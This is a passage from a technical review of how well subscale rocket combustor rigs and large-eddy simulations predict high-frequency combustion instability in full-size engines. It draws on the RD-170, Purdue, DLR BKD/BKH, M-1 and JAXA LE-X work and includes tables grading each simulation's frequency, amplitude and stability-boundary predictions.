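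Engineers mount one full-size injector in a water-cooled chamber that runs at close to atmospheric pressure, and feed it gases at the volume flow rates of the real engine. The injector sits near the wall, where a tangential mode's pressure swings are largest. The engineers choose the chamber's diameter to match the engine's tangential frequency, allowing for the different speed of sound. For the RD-170, Cavitt and colleagues calculated speeds of sound of 1,326 m/s in the engine and 1,220 m/s in the rig. The engine's chamber is 380 mm wide, so the rig's had to be 350 mm wide for both to oscillate at about 2,040 Hz.

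During a test, the engineers hold the fuel flow constant while they slowly raise the oxidizer flow to its maximum and bring it down again. They repeat this at other fuel flows and mark where the pressure swings exceed a chosen limit. This maps the unstable region, and the distance from the engine's operating point to the region's edge serves as a stability margin. Because the rig runs at low pressure, its hardware survives the oscillations and can run for a long time.

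The method depends on the propellants in the real engine being above their critical points, so that they form no droplets. Then only mixing matters, and gases in the rig can mix as the dense fluids do in the engine. The RD-170 doesn't quite meet this condition because its kerosene reaches the injector 183 K below its critical temperature. Cavitt and colleagues therefore had to assume that the hot oxygen heats the kerosene quickly and that evaporation takes negligible time.

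The rig differs from the engine in other ways too. Its Reynolds number is orders of magnitude lower. The gas doesn't reach the speed of sound in the nozzle, so the rig may lose acoustic energy at a different rate. The single flame near one wall leaves much of the chamber cold, which changes the speed of sound and makes the matched diameter uncertain. The rig also has no neighbouring flames, which Cavitt and colleagues say can significantly affect an engine's stability.

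The Korea Aerospace Research Institute worked with Russian engineers on the same approach. *On the Method for Hot-Fire Modeling of High-Frequency Combustion Instability* (Sohn, Seol and Pikalov, 2004) describes a procedure for converting the rig's results to the full engine's pressure and mixture ratio. *Hot-fire injector test for determination of combustion stability boundaries using model chamber* (Shibanov, Pikalov and colleagues, 2005) reports two unstable regions found in firings. *Combustion Stability Boundaries of the Subscale Rocket Chamber with Impinging Jet Injectors* (Seol, Pikalov and colleagues, 2007) also reports two, using injectors whose jets collide.

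Sohn and colleagues recommend the method for screening injectors early in development. This is reasonable, because if one injector has a much wider margin than another in the same rig, that is some evidence in its favour, even if neither margin is right for the engine. Cavitt and colleagues say that small-scale testing will never replace full-scale testing but can reduce the chance of a bad surprise in full-scale tests.

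### A movable oxidizer tube

The Purdue rig has a single injector, and its hot oxidizer flows down a tube into a chamber 38 cm long. A catalyst turns hydrogen peroxide into the oxidizer, a mixture of oxygen and steam at about 1,030 K. Fuel enters near the end of the tube. The design copies features of engines that send hot, oxygen-rich gas to the main injector.

The tube has acoustic modes of its own, and their frequencies depend on its length. In the continuously variable resonance combustor, the inlet at the upstream end of the tube slides during the firing, so one test can cover a whole range of lengths. Yu and colleagues shortened the tube from 19.1 to 9.5 cm while burning methane. The oscillation was weak at both ends of the range and strong in between. They then repeated several lengths with the inlet fixed:

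| Tube length | Frequency | Growth rate (per second) | Final oscillation amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.1 cm | 1,280 Hz | not measurable | 14 kPa |
| 16.5 cm, two firings | 1,260 and 1,290 Hz | 165 and 148 | 241 and 228 kPa |
| 14.0 cm, two firings | 1,300 and 1,330 Hz | 270 and 247 | 221 and 214 kPa |
| 10.2 cm, two firings | 1,370 and 1,410 Hz | 318 and 179 | 131 and 145 kPa |
| 9.5 cm | 1,360 Hz | 37 | 28 kPa |

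Lengthening the tube from 9.5 to 10.2 cm made the final oscillation about five times as large. The oscillation grew fastest at a different length from the one where it ended up largest, so growth rates alone would not have identified the most violent tube. Final amplitudes repeated well between firings, but growth rates did not always, and they differed by almost 80% between two firings at 10.2 cm. This limits how strictly anyone can test a model's growth rates against the rig.

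The chamber's shape at the injector also had a large effect. *Measurement and analysis of an unstable model rocket combustor*, a Purdue dissertation, reports that narrowing the injector face from 1.1 to 0.76 cm in a 25.4 cm chamber raised the oscillations from 2% to 40% of the chamber pressure.

Changing the fuel reversed one of the main results. With a kerosene-type fuel, a tube half a wavelength long was highly unstable when its inlet was choked, so that the oxidizer entered at the speed of sound and pressure waves could not travel back into the supply. With methane, the same combination was the most stable. This raises doubts about substituting methane or propane for kerosene, as the Russian method allows. The result doesn't prove that the substitution fails for the RD-170, because the Purdue fuel was a liquid spray at moderate pressure, but it does make the assumption about fast evaporation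 important.

The Purdue results also agree only partly with full-scale experience. Yu and colleagues cite Russian engine tests, from Dranovsky, in which the worst design was a half-wave tube with an unchoked inlet. When the Purdue rig burned kerosene, its worst design was also a half-wave tube, but with a choked inlet. A designer relying on the rig would have learned correctly that the tube's length matters, but might have chosen the wrong inlet.

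### Forty-two injectors at 80 bar

DLR's BKD combustor is much closer to an engine. *Experimental Investigation of Injection-Coupled High-Frequency Combustion Instabilities* (Armbruster, Hardi and Oschwald, 2021) describes a round chamber 80 mm wide that has 42 coaxial injectors and burns liquid oxygen and hydrogen at up to about 80 bar. The oxygen flows through posts 68 mm long with an inner diameter of 3.6 mm. According to Research Features, the rig releases about 90 MW of heat.

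At 80 bar, with six times as much oxygen as hydrogen by weight, BKD becomes unstable by itself. The first tangential mode oscillates at about 10,000 Hz, and its peak-to-peak pressure swing can reach 43% of the chamber pressure. Light sensors showed that the flames flickered at the resonant frequencies of the oxygen posts. The instability appears when the chamber's first tangential mode has the same frequency as the second lengthwise mode of the posts. The oxygen flow then pulses in time with the chamber's pressure oscillation, and the flames can add energy to the wave.

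At 77.6 bar and a mixture ratio of 5.3, the oxygen posts resonated at 10.2 kHz and the chamber at 10.4 kHz, and the tangential oscillation stayed below 1% of the chamber pressure. The 2% gap between the frequencies was apparently enough to keep the chamber stable. DLR also tested the explanation by attaching small acoustic resonators to the posts. At the operating point that had been unstable, the oscillation became much weaker, with no loss of performance. This is strong evidence for the mechanism because the engineers changed the suspected cause directly.

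The hydrogen's temperature shifts the chamber's frequencies and can therefore switch the instability on or off. Schmitt, Staffelbach and colleagues describe two cases with identical flow rates in *Large-Eddy Simulations of a sub-scale liquid rocket combustor*. The first tangential mode was stable with hydrogen at 57.6 K and excited at 131.7 K, but their simulation predicted the reverse.

The chamber and post frequencies match in BKD because of the chamber's size. In a chamber five times as wide with the same posts, the first tangential mode would fall to about 2,080 Hz, well below the lowest post mode at about 5,000 Hz. The concern would instead be the third tangential mode, which at roughly 4,700 Hz is close to that post mode. An engineer therefore can't apply BKD's unstable operating points to a larger engine, but can use the same method of comparing chamber and post frequencies.

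Some evidence suggests that the mechanism itself transfers to full engines. Armbruster and colleagues report that the same coupling has occurred in full-scale main-stage engines, and that Japan's LE-9 hydrogen engine had instability problems during development. In *Experimental Investigation of Self-Excited Combustion Instabilities in a LOX/LNG Rocket Combustor*, Martin, Armbruster and colleagues found a similar coupling with liquefied natural gas as the fuel, along with a second, lengthwise instability.

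### Forcing the flame with a siren

Experimenters create the pressure oscillations in DLR's BKH rig themselves, so the rig is useful even when its combustion is stable. *Modelling Flame Response of a Coaxial LOX/GH2 Element to High Frequency Acoustic* (Beinke and Tonti, 2017) describes it as a rectangular chamber with windows in both sides and a second nozzle. A toothed wheel spins at this nozzle and interrupts the escaping gas, like a siren. The wheel's speed sets the frequency of the pressure pulses, so the experimenters can tune it to one of the chamber's modes.

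BKH burns liquid oxygen and hydrogen at 40 to 60 bar, so researchers can compare flames below and above oxygen's critical pressure. They film the dense oxygen jets in silhouette with one camera and the light of the flames with another. Research Features reports that the measurements let the team predict how the flame's size and motion change over a wide range of sound levels. *Modeling of a Coaxial Liquid Oxygen/Gaseous Hydrogen Injection Element* (Beinke, Banuti and colleagues, 2019) presents a model of one such flame based on the rig.

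These experiments measure how a flame responds to sound, but the siren puts energy into the wave, so the rig can't show directly whether the flame would have sustained the wave on its own. To find out, researchers would have to combine the measured response with the acoustics and losses of a particular engine.

Even with a window, researchers cannot film heat release directly. They usually film the flame's ultraviolet light instead, which comes mostly from the surface nearest the camera because the hot gas behind it absorbs its own light. Armbruster and colleagues say that brightness has no general relation to heat release in turbulent flames, though treating them as proportional can be justified if the pressure and flame stretching change slowly. BKD's window also covers only the first 18 mm of the chamber. In a model of one of its flames, about 45% of the driving of the instability occurred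 in the first 15 mm, which leaves much of the rest outside the window's view.

### The M-1 injector

One of the best comparisons between a small rig and a full-size chamber comes from the M-1, a hydrogen-oxygen engine with 1.5 million pounds of thrust that NASA and Aerojet developed in the 1960s. *M-1 Injector Development* (Dankhoff, Johnsen and colleagues, 1968) notes that some engine programmes had tried as many as 100 full-scale injectors before finding a satisfactory one. The M-1's engineers wanted their first design to work.

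The M-1's designers started from the injector of the J-2, which had already gone through years of development. In a smaller NASA rig, one injector had become unstable whenever the hydrogen entered less than about 6.5 times as fast as the oxygen. The designers made the M-1's hydrogen enter about 18 times as fast as its oxygen, set the ends of the oxygen tubes back from the injector face, and added baffles in case these measures were not enough.

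They also built a rig with a hundredth of the engine's thrust. It had the same pressure, element spacing and chamber length as the engine, but only 51 of the engine's 3,248 full-size elements. The rig's chamber was 13.7 cm wide, compared with 107 cm for the engine's, so its first tangential frequency was almost eight times too high. For some tests the engineers lengthened the rig's chamber, hoping that its lengthwise mode would imitate the engine's tangential mode.

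In 66 firings, the rig never screeched near the planned operating conditions. Weak lengthwise oscillations appeared twice, both times in the long chamber and far from those conditions. Dankhoff and colleagues concluded that these results could not be related quantitatively to tangential oscillations in the engine.

The rig predicted combustion efficiency and baffle cooling better than it predicted tangential waves. It reached an efficiency of about 99%, and the full-size injector reached 96%. The engineers attributed most of the difference to the hydrogen they used to cool the baffles and walls. They also tested 25 samples of cooled baffle in the rig, and the design they chose worked at full size, although some outer sections eroded and needed about 15% more coolant. Efficiency and cooling depend mainly on conditions near each element, which the rig reproduced, whereas a tangential wave involves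 the whole chamber.

The full-size injector ran stably at its normal conditions from the start. To find its stability margin, engineers gradually cooled the hydrogen from its normal 78 K until the chamber went unstable at 42 to 45 K. When they warmed the hydrogen again, the instability lasted until about 55 K, so the chamber had a bistable zone of the kind theory predicts. Without baffles, instability began at the same temperature, but the pressure peaks were more than 1,000 psi, compared with less than 100 psi with baffles.

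The M-1 shows that a team can get a stable injector on the first try by building on a proven design and leaving a large margin. It is weaker evidence that stability can be predicted. Dankhoff and colleagues say that experience, rig tests and analysis together "did not allow the confident prediction of acoustic stability margin", so they had to fire the full-size injector to find it. They had also used the time-lag theory to forecast that the third and fourth tangential modes, at 2,000 to 3,000 Hz, were the most likely to go unstable. When they induced an instability with the baffles in place, the records showed no definite mode, so the test did not settle whether the forecast was right.

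### Forecasts that later tests contradicted

Tests like these led engineers in the 1960s to treat cold hydrogen as a main warning sign of instability. *Improving Validation of Predictive Tools for Injector-Coupled Combustion Instabilities* (Hardi, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes European engineers' attempts to apply that experience to new rigs. In 2011 the company Astrium slowly cooled the hydrogen in a small combustor to conditions where they expected instability. None occurred with either of two types of injector, and the burning generally became smoother as the hydrogen got colder. BKD, by contrast, became unstable with fairly warm hydrogen, under conditions that the old criteria classed as stable.

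The old rule came from real firings, but it described how hydrogen temperature affected particular chambers. If the temperature acts partly by shifting the frequencies of the chamber's modes toward or away from those of the oxygen posts, then cooling the hydrogen can make one design more stable and another less stable.

DLR knew the mechanism but still couldn't produce the instability on demand. Its engineers built another rig, BKN, with one large injector, and designed it so that the oxygen post and the chamber would resonate together. In the first tests, the chamber's lowest lengthwise mode was at about 2,400 Hz, and they expected the oxygen post to resonate at about 2,680 Hz. This 12% gap was too wide to produce an instability. Calculations of the chamber's frequencies were off by as much as 14%, a large error when a 2% gap seems to have kept BKD stable. Hardi and colleagues expect to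 be able to match the frequencies in later tests by adjusting the injector.

One way to deal with this uncertainty is to vary the frequency during the test. The patent application *Rocket Injector Subscale Stability Assessment with Telescoping Piston* (Graham, Lamont and Sisco) proposes using a piston to change the chamber's length while an injector is firing. This would show which frequencies the injector responds to without anyone having to predict them first.

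### The Purdue plan for full-scale forecasts

Yu and colleagues want to forecast full-engine stability by combining rigs, detailed simulations and simpler engineering models. They start with a hypothesis about what drives the instability and test it in a rig with representative injector elements. They then simulate the rig in detail to get quantities that sensors can't measure, including the time lag and strength of the flame's response at each point along the chamber. They put these values into a fast acoustic model, which calculates growth rates for the rig and could in principle calculate them for a full-size chamber.

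Their first trial compared two versions of the Purdue rig that differed in the size of the step where the tube meets the chamber. The combined method correctly predicted that the version with the smaller step would be less stable. But they had to multiply the strength of the flame's response by 1.8 to get growth rates comparable with the measured ones.

Without any flame response, the acoustic model gave the chamber with the smaller step a growth rate of −962 per second. With the corrected response, the growth rate was +145, so the flame contributed about 1,107. If this contribution is roughly proportional to the strength of the response, the uncorrected response would have contributed about 615. The growth rate would then have been about −350, and the model would have wrongly predicted that the rig was stable. Even after the correction, a flame response 13% weaker would reduce the growth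 rate to zero.

Yu and colleagues used a measured growth rate to choose the factor of 1.8, but designers of a new full-size engine would have to know the right factor before the first firing. The 2011 trial covered only laboratory combustors, so it did not test whether results from a rig predict how a full engine behaves.

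## What large-eddy simulation has and has not predicted

The flame response that Yu and colleagues had to multiply by 1.8 came from a detailed simulation of the flow in their rig. More ambitious simulations compute the flame and the sound together for a whole chamber. The usual method is large-eddy simulation (LES), which computes the pressure, velocity, temperature and composition of the gas at millions of points, often in time steps of a few billionths of a second. The simulation therefore produces both of the fluctuations in the Rayleigh integral. In principle, an engineer could enter the shape of a new chamber and its propellant flows and see whether an oscillation grows.

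### What the grid resolves and what models fill in

The most exact method, direct numerical simulation, uses a grid fine enough to resolve the smallest eddies and the thin zone where the flame reacts. *Direct Numerical Simulation of Thermoacoustically Unstable Flames* (Cookman, King and colleagues, 2026) applies it to flames in laboratory tubes. Even for a tube one metre long, the simulation covered only the region around the flame and represented the rest by delayed echoes, which cut the computation by 98%. A rocket chamber would require far too much computation for this method. LES uses a coarser grid, computes the large eddies and models the effect of everything smaller than a grid cell.

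Each value on the grid is an average over a small volume. Modellers weight the velocity by density, so that $\tilde u=\overline{\rho u}/\bar\rho$, where the bar means a plain average. The momentum equation then becomes

$$\frac{\partial \bar\rho\tilde u_i}{\partial t}+\frac{\partial \bar\rho\tilde u_i\tilde u_j}{\partial x_j}=-\frac{\partial\bar p}{\partial x_i}+\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\Big[\bar\tau_{ij}-\bar\rho\,(\widetilde{u_iu_j}-\tilde u_i\tilde u_j)\Big]$$

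where $\tau_{ij}$ is the viscous stress. The grid supplies everything here except $\widetilde{u_iu_j}$, the average of a product. If the gas in half of a cell moves at +10 m/s and the gas in the other half at −10 m/s, the average velocity is zero but the average of its square is 100 m²/s². The gas is mixing vigorously, although the grid shows it at rest.

Most modellers treat this unresolved motion as extra viscosity. The Smagorinsky model sets this viscosity to $(C_s\Delta)^2|\tilde S|$, where $C_s$ is a constant, $\Delta$ is the cell size and $|\tilde S|$ is the rate at which the resolved flow shears. *Impact of Fuel Injection Temperature Dynamics* (2025), an LES study of several oxygen-methane flames burning side by side, uses a version that estimates $C_s$ from the flow as the simulation runs.

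Burning raises a similar problem. Suppose that half of a cell holds pure oxygen and the other half pure hydrogen. The average composition looks like a perfect explosive mixture, but only the boundary between the halves can burn. Modellers therefore track the mixture fraction $Z$, the share of the local mass that came from the fuel, and how much it varies within each cell. They assume a shape for the distribution $P(Z)$ and average over a table of small flames that they computed beforehand:

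$$\tilde\psi=\int_0^1\psi(Z)\,P(Z)\,dZ$$

Here $\psi$ can be the temperature or the amount of any chemical species.

Simulations also need realistic propellant properties at high pressure. For oxygen at about 80 bar and 108 K in DLR's 42-injector BKD chamber, the ideal gas law gives a density of 286 kg per cubic metre, but the real value is about 1,100. Modellers usually replace the ideal gas law with the Soave-Redlich-Kwong equation, which accounts for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them.

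Near the walls, the gas cools within a layer too thin for most grids to resolve. Many modellers use detached-eddy simulation, a hybrid that models all of the turbulence near the walls and switches to LES farther out. Some assume that no heat leaves through the wall, while others fix the wall's temperature and use a formula for the layer. This choice can change whether the simulated chamber is stable. *Combustion dynamics of ten-injector rocket engine using flamelet progress variable* (Zhan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a single-injector chamber, simulated by Nguyen and Sirignano, that became unstable by itself. When they held the walls at a fixed temperature, the chamber became stable against small disturbances, but a large one could still trigger the instability.

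Sound is comparatively easy to resolve because its wavelength is long. BKD's 10 kHz wave is about 14 cm long, while the hydrogen enters the chamber through ring-shaped gaps 0.25 mm wide.

### Why kerosene is harder than hydrogen

Hydrogen and oxygen react so quickly that many modellers assume they burn as soon as they mix. This assumption isn't obviously safe. In *Numerical Investigation of Flame-Acoustic Interaction at Resonant and Non-Resonant Conditions*, Horchler, Fechter and Hardi (2024) note that turbulence and chemistry near the injector both act over about a microsecond, but they cite work showing that tabulated flames remain valid there. For hydrogen, the larger uncertainty is probably the mixing just beyond the injector, where the passages are narrow and the grid has few cells. Methane reacts more slowly, so the choice of chemistry model matters more.

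Kerosene has far more complicated chemistry than either, and in engines like the F-1 it also enters as a spray. A grid with ten cells across a 0.15 mm droplet would need about 300 trillion cells per cubic metre, so modellers treat droplets as particles carried by the gas and use separate formulas for how the jets break up and how the droplets heat and evaporate. These formulas are the least certain part of a kerosene simulation, because by Sirignano's rule an error in droplet size causes an equal or larger error in the slowest part of the time lag.

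The droplets also respond to the sound wave, and the wave responds to their burning. Mao, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric flame-vortex dynamics induced by self-excited transverse instability*, say this tight coupling makes high-frequency instabilities in spray flames hard to predict. They were still testing whether LES could capture such an instability in a laboratory burner with two flames. Most of the rocket simulations that follow model hydrogen or methane combustion, so they are only weak evidence about an engine like the F-1.

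### A chamber that needed a push

Urbano, Selle and colleagues (2016), in *Exploration of combustion instability triggering using Large Eddy Simulation*, simulated all of BKD, from the domes that feed its 42 injectors to the nozzle. They knew of no earlier LES of a self-excited sideways instability in a complete rocket chamber. They compared the chamber's unstable operating point at about 80 bar with a stable one at about 70 bar. DLR had run the unstable point with six times as much oxygen as hydrogen by weight, and the stable one with four times as much.

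Both simulated cases settled and stayed quiet, with typical pressure fluctuations below 0.2 bar. A pressure pulse in the shape of the first tangential mode was then added to imitate a bomb test. At the 70 bar point, pulses of 2.5, 5 and 8 bar all died away, leaving little trace after about 3 ms. At the 80 bar point, pulses of 2.5 and 5 bar also died away, but a 10 bar pulse grew into a limit cycle.

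The simulation thus ranked the two cases correctly, but the instability did not start by itself in the unstable case. The ranking is also a little uncertain because the team did not try a 10 bar pulse at the stable point.

One possible reason is that the grid damped the waves too much. It had 70 million elements, whereas the team had estimated from simulations of a single injector that a high-fidelity LES would need more than 500 million. Another possible reason is that the real chamber was also bistable and its own noise pushed it over the threshold. Its pressure was already swinging with an amplitude of about 4 bar (8 bar from peak to trough) before it became unstable, but in the simulation even a 5 bar pulse died away. The simulated chamber therefore seems to have been more stable than the real one, unless it mattered that DLR's engineers reached the unstable point gradually. They changed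 the flows over some 20 seconds, far longer than an LES can cover.

Once the simulated oscillation had started, it was much like the measured one. Its frequency was 10,700 Hz, against 10,260 Hz in the test, and a second peak appeared at 21,400 Hz, against 20,500 Hz. At its strongest point, the pressure fluctuation had a root-mean-square value of 10.7 bar, which for a pure tone is a swing of about 30 bar from peak to trough. DLR measured swings of up to 43% of the chamber pressure, or about 34 bar.

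The simulation predicted other quantities less accurately. It made the pressure drop across the hydrogen injectors about three times too large, because the grid had only five cells across the narrowest part of the passage. Some oxygen left the nozzle unburned, which lowered the chamber pressure by 5 to 7%. Urbano and colleagues argue that the wrong pressure drop did not matter for the main mode, since the hydrogen passages played little part in it. A separate acoustic calculation gave nearly the same frequencies when the hydrogen dome was left out.

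A Korean group, Hwang, Sung and colleagues, simulated the same chamber with different software and more detailed chemistry in *Real-Gas-Flamelet-Model-Based Numerical Simulation and Combustion Instability Analysis* (2021). According to Zhan and colleagues, even with the more detailed chemistry, the simulation still needed an imposed pulse above a threshold to start the oscillation.

### The wrong answer on a finer grid

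In 2017, Schmitt, Staffelbach and colleagues tried to simulate BKD becoming unstable on its own. They used 300 million elements to simulate DLR's stable case, with hydrogen at 57.6 K, and its unstable case, with hydrogen at 131.7 K.

The simulated chamber with cold hydrogen ran for about 10 ms with pressure swings of about 4 bar. The oscillation then suddenly grew, and by 17 ms it had settled at about 13 bar from peak to trough. Schmitt and colleagues believed this was the first time a simulation of a realistic hydrogen-oxygen chamber had gone unstable by itself. However, the chamber with cold hydrogen should have been stable, and the one with warm hydrogen, which should have oscillated, stayed below 3 bar throughout.

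The simulated oscillation had a similar frequency, dominant modes and size to the one DLR had measured in the unstable tests, perhaps because the computed flows in the two cases differed so little. The team suspected that the wrong case went unstable because the grid was still too coarse in the ring-shaped hydrogen passages.

Before simulating BKD, the researchers had checked their code on Mascotte, a single-injector rig at ONERA. The computed flames had the right shape and spread at the right distance from the injector. A code can therefore pass a standard test of flame shape and still predict the opposite of the observed stability. The length of the simulation also matters, because anyone who had stopped the cold case after 9 ms would have called it stable.

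Schmitt and Staffelbach (2022), in *REST HF-9 test case*, returned to BKD and simulated one unstable condition. This time the simulation reproduced the dominant mode that DLR had observed, which was strongly coupled to the oxygen tubes. When they made the grid coarser, the average flow hardly changed, but the growth and final amplitude of the oscillation could change completely. Engineers often accept a grid once refining it no longer changes the average flow, so they could accept one that gives the wrong stability.

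### Four computations of one flame

Comparing results from different research groups helps separate grid errors from differences between models. In the REST network, French and German companies and laboratories compute the same case with their own codes. *REST HF-10 test case* (Schmitt, Kaess and colleagues, 2022) compares four computations of a single flame of liquid oxygen and methane at 100 bar. DLR used detached-eddy simulation, and the French laboratory EM2C used LES. ONERA and the rocket maker ArianeGroup used methods that model all of the turbulence.

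ArianeGroup and ONERA got a flame about 150 mm long, while LES and detached-eddy simulation gave about 80 mm. The heat release, averaged across the chamber, differed by up to a factor of two among the three groups that reported it. Schmitt, Kaess and colleagues call this a large remaining uncertainty because heat release directly affects how strongly the flame drives the sound. For comparison, Yu and colleagues' correction of 1.8 was enough to determine whether the Purdue rig came out stable or unstable.

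The DLR and EM2C simulations agreed on the length of the flame but not on the first 50 mm, where DLR's oxygen jet stayed intact for longer. In a companion paper, Horchler, Fechter and colleagues (2022) report that DLR's grid was fine enough for this case. If so, the difference must come at least partly from something other than that grid's resolution. Schmitt, Kaess and colleagues suspect the types of mesh and the models of small-scale turbulence.

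The groups also made the propellant flow pulsate by 10% to see how the flame reacted. When the methane pulsated at 5,000 Hz, the ripples in ArianeGroup's and EM2C's flames lined up well. When the oxygen pulsated at 1,000 Hz, ArianeGroup's and ONERA's ripples drifted out of step farther down the chamber. This timing matters because it determines whether a flame feeds a wave or damps it. The flame exists only as a computer test case, so there are no measurements to show which model is right.

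### Purdue's rig and larger methane chambers

Researchers often test simulations against Purdue's single-injector rig because it can burn gaseous methane, so the simulation doesn't have to model a fuel spray. Zhan and colleagues review several attempts. Early simulations used very simple chemistry. When Sardeshmukh and colleagues tracked 31 chemical species instead, the size of the simulated pressure oscillation came closer to the measured value. Nguyen and colleagues matched the measurements well with less computation by looking up 27 species in a table.

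Detailed chemistry alone was not enough to predict the oscillation's strength. Pant and colleagues also used a complex set of reactions, but their table contained only steadily burning flames, and the simulated oscillation was too weak. Nguyen and Sirignano's table also included flames close to going out. In their simulation of the most unstable case, parts of the flame went out and relit during each cycle, and the pulses of heat from relighting drove the oscillation.

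Zhan and colleagues also describe simulations by Xiong and colleagues of a chamber with 82 injectors that Rocketdyne had tested. With the standard burning rate, the simulated chamber oscillated only lengthwise. When Xiong's team slowed the chemistry, the lengthwise oscillation weakened and the first tangential mode appeared, which agreed better with the test. This is useful evidence that simple chemistry makes the simulated propellants burn too fast. The simulations would have failed as a forecast, because the team needed the test result to know which of its four burning rates to believe.

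Zhan and colleagues' own simulation of a ten-injector engine at about 200 bar was also sensitive to the chemistry model. With one-step chemistry, the strongest oscillation was the first tangential mode at 2,600 Hz. With a table based on 12 species, it was a combined lengthwise and tangential mode at 3,200 Hz. Sound-absorbing cavities tuned to 2,600 Hz would have missed the 3,200 Hz mode. The 12-species model gave a more realistic chamber temperature, which is a reason to prefer its result, but Zhan and colleagues had no test firing of this engine to compare it with.

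Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction between acoustics and flame dynamics in a multi-element liquid rocket engine*, simulated five of the Purdue rig's injectors in a virtual chamber 11.4 cm wide, using about 9.2 million cells. They reduced the methane flow in steps, from 1.7 times the amount that the oxygen could burn to 0.3 times. From 1.7 to 0.5, the pressure oscillated along the length of the chamber. At 0.4, several oscillations competed and the pressure never quite repeated. At 0.3, the chamber had a weak oscillation in the second tangential mode.

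This is a definite forecast that someone could test by building the chamber. The simulation simplifies the chemistry to two steps and assumes that the walls lose no heat and the inlets reflect sound like rigid walls. The chamber runs at only about 13 bar, but Liu and colleagues argue that the results apply to some extent to engines at much higher pressure, because the hot propellants behave almost like ideal gases.

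### Japan's full-scale runs

The Japanese space agency JAXA set out to simulate the LE-X, a forerunner of the LE-9 engine, with all 528 of its injectors. JAXA's *Large-eddy simulation of a full-scale liquid rocket engine combustor* describes the first attempt, in the year to March 2021. The simulated chamber burned hydrogen and oxygen at 82 bar, and the grid had 5.9 billion points. To save time, the team first computed a developed flame for each of the three injector types and copied the results to all 528 positions.

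The team planned to simulate about 3.5 ms in more than a million time steps. After about 30,000 steps, the pressure and temperature near the recessed tips of the injectors reached impossible values and the calculation failed. It had covered less than 0.1 ms, which is too short to give any information about stability, because a single cycle of a 2,000 Hz wave takes 0.5 ms.

JAXA blamed the failure partly on a poor grid around the injectors. The flames of neighbouring injectors may also have pushed each other into regions where the grid cells were too large. The main difficulty was the sharp boundary between cold oxygen and hot gas, where the density changes by a factor of several hundred and small numerical errors can grow quickly.

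JAXA's second report under the same title, covering the following year, describes a new method for keeping the calculation stable at this boundary. The simulation used 2.6 billion points and now covered about 3.8 ms of engine time. In it, pressure waves spun around the chamber, bounced between the axis and the wall, and travelled up into the oxygen tubes. All of these are plausible ways for an engine to oscillate.

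But the simulated waves were far too strong, at what the team called "a level that could not occur in reality". They disturbed the propellant flow so badly that the simulation could not reproduce stable combustion. The model left out the resonators that absorb sound in the real combustor. The team also thought that the artificial starting conditions had set off large waves, and that it would need a way to damp them. Towards the end, the measures that kept the calculation stable also blurred the flames.

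Engineers eventually solved the LE-9's instability problems by redesigning the oxygen injectors, according to Horchler, Fechter and Hardi. Neither of JAXA's runs produced a result that could have guided that redesign.

### Marks for frequency, amplitude and stability

The table separates attempts to reproduce a known test from forecasts, and marks the frequency, amplitude and stability boundary separately.

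| Simulation | Grade | Frequency or mode | Amplitude | Stability boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKD, Urbano and colleagues | Reproduced a known difference | 3 to 4% too high | About right | Right order, but only with an imposed pulse |
| BKD, Schmitt and colleagues | Failed to reproduce a known trend | About right | Similar to the unstable tests | Reversed |
| BKD, Schmitt and Staffelbach | Reproduced a known result | Right mode | Depends on the grid | One condition only |
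| BKH with siren, Horchler and colleagues | Reproduced a known result | Right shift | Too high | Not tested |
| Purdue rig, Nguyen and colleagues | Reproduced a known result | Not reported in the review | Good | Sensitive to wall temperature |
| 82 injectors, Xiong and colleagues | Reproduced a known result after adjustment | Right mode after adjustment | Not reported in the review | Not mapped |
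| LE-X, JAXA | Failed to reproduce stable burning | Not compared | Impossibly large | Wrong |
| Ten injectors, Zhan and colleagues | Forecast without a test | Depends on the chemistry | No test | No test |
| Five injectors, Liu and colleagues | Forecast without a test | No test | No test | No test |

None of these simulations successfully predicted the behavior of a real engine before it was fired. The two forecasts in the table are for chambers that exist only on a computer, and in every other case the researchers could compare their results with existing test data.

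Large-eddy simulation predicts frequency best, which is not surprising, since frequency depends mostly on the size of the chamber and the speed of sound. Its predictions of amplitude are mixed. In their simulations of the siren-driven BKH rig, Horchler, Fechter and Hardi consistently got oscillations that were too strong, even though they knew exactly how the siren was forcing the gas.

Large-eddy simulation has done worst at predicting the stability boundary, which is what a designer most needs to know. In BKD, a gap of about 2% between the frequencies of the oxygen tubes and the chamber seems to have been enough to prevent instability. Urbano and colleagues' frequencies were off by more than that. Equal errors in the two frequencies would leave the gap unchanged, but there is no reason to expect equal errors, because the tubes' frequency depends on cold oxygen and the chamber's mostly on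 hot gas. Hardi and colleagues recall that earlier, simpler calculations for BKD generally put the tubes' frequency too low and the chamber's too high, and so missed the match that makes BKD unstable.

### What the simulations have explained

A simulation that gets the boundary wrong can still show how an oscillation works once it is under way. BKD's sensors record the pressure at a few points, whereas an LES gives the pressure and heat release everywhere. Urbano, Douasbin and Selle (2017), in *Analysis of coaxial-flame response during transverse combustion instability*, used the earlier BKD simulation to work out where the wave gained and lost energy. They wrote the balance as

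$$\frac{dE}{dt}=R+D-F$$

where $E$ is the energy of the disturbance, $R$ is the power it gains from the flames, $D$ is the power it exchanges with vortices in the flow (positive if the wave gains) and $F$ is the power that leaves through the boundaries.

The flames where the pressure swings most drove the first tangential mode. Along the line across the chamber where the pressure barely changes, the gas sloshes sideways. The flames there added little energy to the mode, and vortices took energy out. This suggests that engineers can model the flames that drive the mode by their response to pressure at the injector, without a full account of the sideways motion.

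In the stable case, the flames and vortices also added energy to the wave. The oscillation died away only because more energy left through the boundaries. A designer who looked only at the flames would have classed both cases as potentially unstable.

The original simulation also showed that about 80% of the driving came from burning within 4 cm of the injector, in a chamber just over 20 cm long. When the initial pulse doubled from 5 to 10 bar, the power from the flames rose by a factor of 4.9. It would have risen by a factor of four if the flames had responded in proportion to the wave. A chamber needs this extra driving at large amplitude to be bistable.

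LES has also helped explain why calculated frequencies miss the measured ones. A strong sideways wave shortens the flames, which changes the temperature and the speed of sound near the injector. An acoustic calculation by Urbano, Selle and colleagues put the first tangential mode at 10,400 Hz when it used sound speeds from their quiet simulation, and close to 10,700 Hz when it used those from the oscillating simulation. In the BKH rig, strong forcing raised the frequencies of two of the chamber's other modes by 200 to 250 Hz, and Horchler, Fechter and Hardi reproduced the shift. This finding is fairly secure because experiments show the same flame shortening and change in frequency.

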